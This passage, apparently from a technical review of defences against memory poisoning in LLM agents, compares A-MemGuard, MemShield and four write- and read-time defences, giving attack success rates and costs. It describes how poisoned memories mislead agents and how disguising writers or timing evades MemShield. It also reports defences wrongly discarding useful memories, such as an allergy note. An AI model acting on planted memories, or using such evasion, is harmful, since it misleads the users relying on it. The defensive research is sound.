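| Health records, REALM, LLaMA 8B | 100% → 0% | 100% → 6% | 49% → 39% |
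| Question answering, DPR, GPT-4o-mini | 20% → 2% | 36% → 23% | 63% → 77% |
| Question answering, DPR, LLaMA 8B | 38% → 0% | 48% → 43% | 52% → 66% |
| Question answering, REALM, GPT-4o-mini | 25% → 6% | 28% → 18% | 71% → 77% |
| Question answering, REALM, LLaMA 8B | 32% → 18% | 54% → 34% | 60% → 54% |

The abstract says the defence cuts attack success by over 95%, but only some of the retrieval figures here show a cut that large. The end-to-end attack success rate fell by 64% to 94% for health records and by 11% to 36% for question answering, where ordinary wrong answers probably inflate the rate both with and without the defence. The defence lowered the success rate of a MINJA-style attack on multiple-choice questions from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with LLaMA.

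The abstract also describes the loss in ordinary performance as minimal. That is fair for some set-ups, but the health-records agent lost about ten points of accuracy in one set-up and twelve in another.

Removing the lesson memory from one health-records set-up raised the end-to-end attack rate only from 36% to 41%, but lowered accuracy from 64% to 38%. The lessons seem to have helped the agent do its job more than resist the attack.

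Retrieving more memories made the defence stronger. As the number rose from two to eight, the attack's success rate fell from 42% to 4%, presumably because there were more clean memories to compare with the poison. In Sunil and colleagues' tests of MINJA, retrieving more records helped the attacker, because the agent in those tests put them all in the prompt without comparing them.

Li and colleagues later tested A-MemGuard on the MPBench attacks and found a smaller benefit. It lowered the end-to-end rate from 26.7% to 13.1% with GPT-5.6-terra, and from 49.8% to 41.0% with GPT-4o-mini. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent wrote the poison to memory in 80.4% of cases with or without the defence, because A-MemGuard doesn't control what gets stored.

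Comparing memories works only while most of them are genuine. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) argues that an attacker can plant enough similar entries that they become the norm. A genuine memory would then stand out, and the system might drop it and save the reasoning in it as a mistake to avoid.

### Checking who wrote the memories, and when

A defence that looks for coordination can benefit when an attacker plants many entries. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, start with the metadata of the retrieved records: who wrote each one, when, and in what context, such as a particular session. They calculate three numbers between 0 and 1:

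- **Temporal burst** is the share of pairs of records written within a set time of each other.
- **Writer overlap** is 1 minus the number of different writers divided by the number of records.
- **Context overlap** is the largest share of records that come from the same context.

In their example, someone asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. The system retrieves four records. One writer wrote three of them two seconds apart in a single session, and all three answer yes. The fourth is a legitimate definition.

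Three of the six possible pairs are close in time, so temporal burst is 3/6 = 0.50. Two writers wrote the four records, so writer overlap is 1 − 2/4 = 0.50. Context overlap is 3/4 = 0.75. A formula combines these into a score of 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the set without examining its text.

If the metadata looks normal, a language model judges each record separately and estimates the probability that it is malicious. MemShield uses the highest probability as the score for the whole set and flags the set if that score is above a second threshold.

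To choose that threshold, the researchers use conformal prediction, a statistical method based on ranking. They first run the judge on N sets of clean records. Suppose N is 30 and they place the threshold at the 29th score from the bottom. If a new clean set comes from the same kind of traffic, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 31 places in the ranking. Only the top two places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/31, or about 6.5%. The general bound is

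P(false alarm) ≤ α + 1/(N + 1),

where α is the false-alarm rate the operator is aiming for. With α at 0.05 and N at 30, the bound is about 8.2%. A larger clean sample brings it closer to 5%.

The bound holds for any judge, including a useless one. When Mistral-7B was the judge, it gave probabilities so close to 1 that the threshold also rose to 1. The judge then raised no false alarms, but it caught no attacks either.

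The bound also holds only if future records resemble the clean sample, and it covers only the judge. The metadata check has its own threshold, set to flag about 5% of clean sets, so the two stages together could wrongly flag up to about 13% of them. Deshmukh and Das say in their abstract that the combined system stays within the 8.2% bound, but the presentation by Deshmukh and colleagues gives an average false-alarm rate of 9.6%. The rate was above 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset.

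MemShield caught 99% of the coordinated attacks on average. The metadata check alone caught the same share, while the judge alone caught 38%. Running the metadata check first cut the number of calls to the judge by about two-thirds.

An attacker who knows about the check can disguise the pattern. Using different writers lowered the detection rate to 73%, spreading the entries over time lowered it to 87%, and disguising all three signs lowered it to 47%. MemShield isn't designed to catch a single poisoned entry, since one entry can't show coordination. It therefore doesn't cover CorruptRAG or any memory attack that needs only one successful write.

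MemShield also depends on the system recording each entry's writer, time and context when it stores the entry. Without those records, there is nothing to compare when the system reads the entry later.

### Poison that stays and checks that repeat

A read-time check leaves the poison in the store. If the check misses a poisoned entry once, the agent may act on it and record what it did, which is how Yang and colleagues saw poison spread into new memories. The entry also remains dangerous to any other program that reads the same store without the check. An operator can reduce this risk by quarantining whatever the check catches, but a false alarm would then withhold a harmless entry from later requests too.

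Checking at reading time also repeats work, because the system checks a memory again each time the agent uses it. If an agent considers n new entries and later handles q requests with k memories each, checking every entry separately takes n checks at writing time and q × k at reading time. Reading-time checks also delay the reply, whereas a system can often check new entries after it has answered.

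### What four defences cost on harmless conversations

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, September 2026) measures the drawbacks of defences when nobody is attacking, which is the normal situation for most agents. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the memory system Mem0 read five long conversations from the LoCoMo benchmark, each cut to 150 turns, and answered 255 questions about them. Bhowmik ran each set-up three times and changed only the defence between set-ups.

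Three of the defences acted before anything was stored. Sanitisation blocked turns that matched any of eight patterns for phrases common in injected commands. Provenance checking blocked turns that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection used the model to judge whether each turn looked suspicious.

The fourth defence, a reranker, worked at reading time. For each question, the agent retrieved ten memories, and the model decided whether to trust or drop each one.

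| Defence | Stage | Change in accuracy, in points | Added tokens | Wrongly blocked or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | Write | +0.7 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Provenance checking | Write | +0.8 | 0% | 0% of turns |
| Anomaly detection | Write | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns |
| Reranker | Read | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories |
| All four | Both | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories |

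None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy. The study is too small to rule out a loss of one or two points, and for the reranker the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.8.

The apparent gain of 4.7 points probably isn't a benefit of the defence. Blocking one turn changes what Mem0 extracts from later turns, so the agent ends up with different memories. Even with provenance checking, which never blocked anything, accuracy on one conversation differed by nine points from the undefended run.

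An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered the score by 4.4 points. Bhowmik later found that the reranker tests had used a different model from the tests without a defense. The change of model accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points, and the remaining 1.5 points were too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

The zeros for sanitisation and provenance checking are less reassuring than they look. LoCoMo doesn't record where its turns come from, so the provenance check treated every turn as the user's and had nothing to block. An agent that learns from web pages and emails could lose a lot of useful information under the same rule. SAGE-Mem's requirement for independent support clearly caused this kind of loss.

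The token totals depend on how often the agent stores turns and how often it answers questions. There were about three turns to store for every question, and checking the memories for one question took about six times as many tokens as checking one turn. An agent that answers many questions from a store that rarely changes would therefore use many more tokens on the reranker than on anomaly detection.

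### Who bears the false alarms?

When a defence blocks a useful memory, it mostly harms the user, but the operator chooses the defence and sets its threshold. The user may not notice that the memory is missing. For example, if an assistant discards a note about a nut allergy before suggesting a restaurant, the suggestion still looks normal.

In Bhowmik's tests, the reranker withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, though average accuracy didn't fall. An outside reviewer examined 50 of the withheld memories, with Bhowmik deciding four uncertain cases, and there was good reason to distrust only two. Of the other 48, 26 were relevant to the question, and in three of those cases the agent gave a wrong answer where it had been right without the defence.

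The reranker tended to remove the same memories repeatedly, an average of 2.4 times each. It judged each memory without the question or the original conversation, so it had no new evidence that might change its decision. Wrongly refusing to store a memory can do even more damage, because the memory is then unavailable for every later answer unless the system kept a copy.

Other defences can reduce an agent's normal performance much more. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, with one combination of model and retriever, a small classifier lowered the health-records agent's accuracy from 83% to 19% when there was no attack. Bhowmik cites a result from the AgentDojo benchmark in which an injection detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69% to 41.5%.

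The errors also won't affect everyone equally. A defence that relies on majority agreement is likely to reject true information that is new or unusual. If a user has just become vegetarian, the one new memory may be outnumbered by several old ones about steak restaurants. A metadata check may flag an employee who writes all the notes for a project in one afternoon. *GuardRAG* (2026) groups similar retrieved documents and removes suspicious groups, but honest documents that agree closely can also look like a coordinated attack.

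Bhowmik suggests giving the reranker the question and the original turn. This would use more tokens, and the study didn't test it. A system could also tell the user when it has withheld a memory and let them restore it. Restoring a memory that affects money or access would need the same safeguards as approving a new one.
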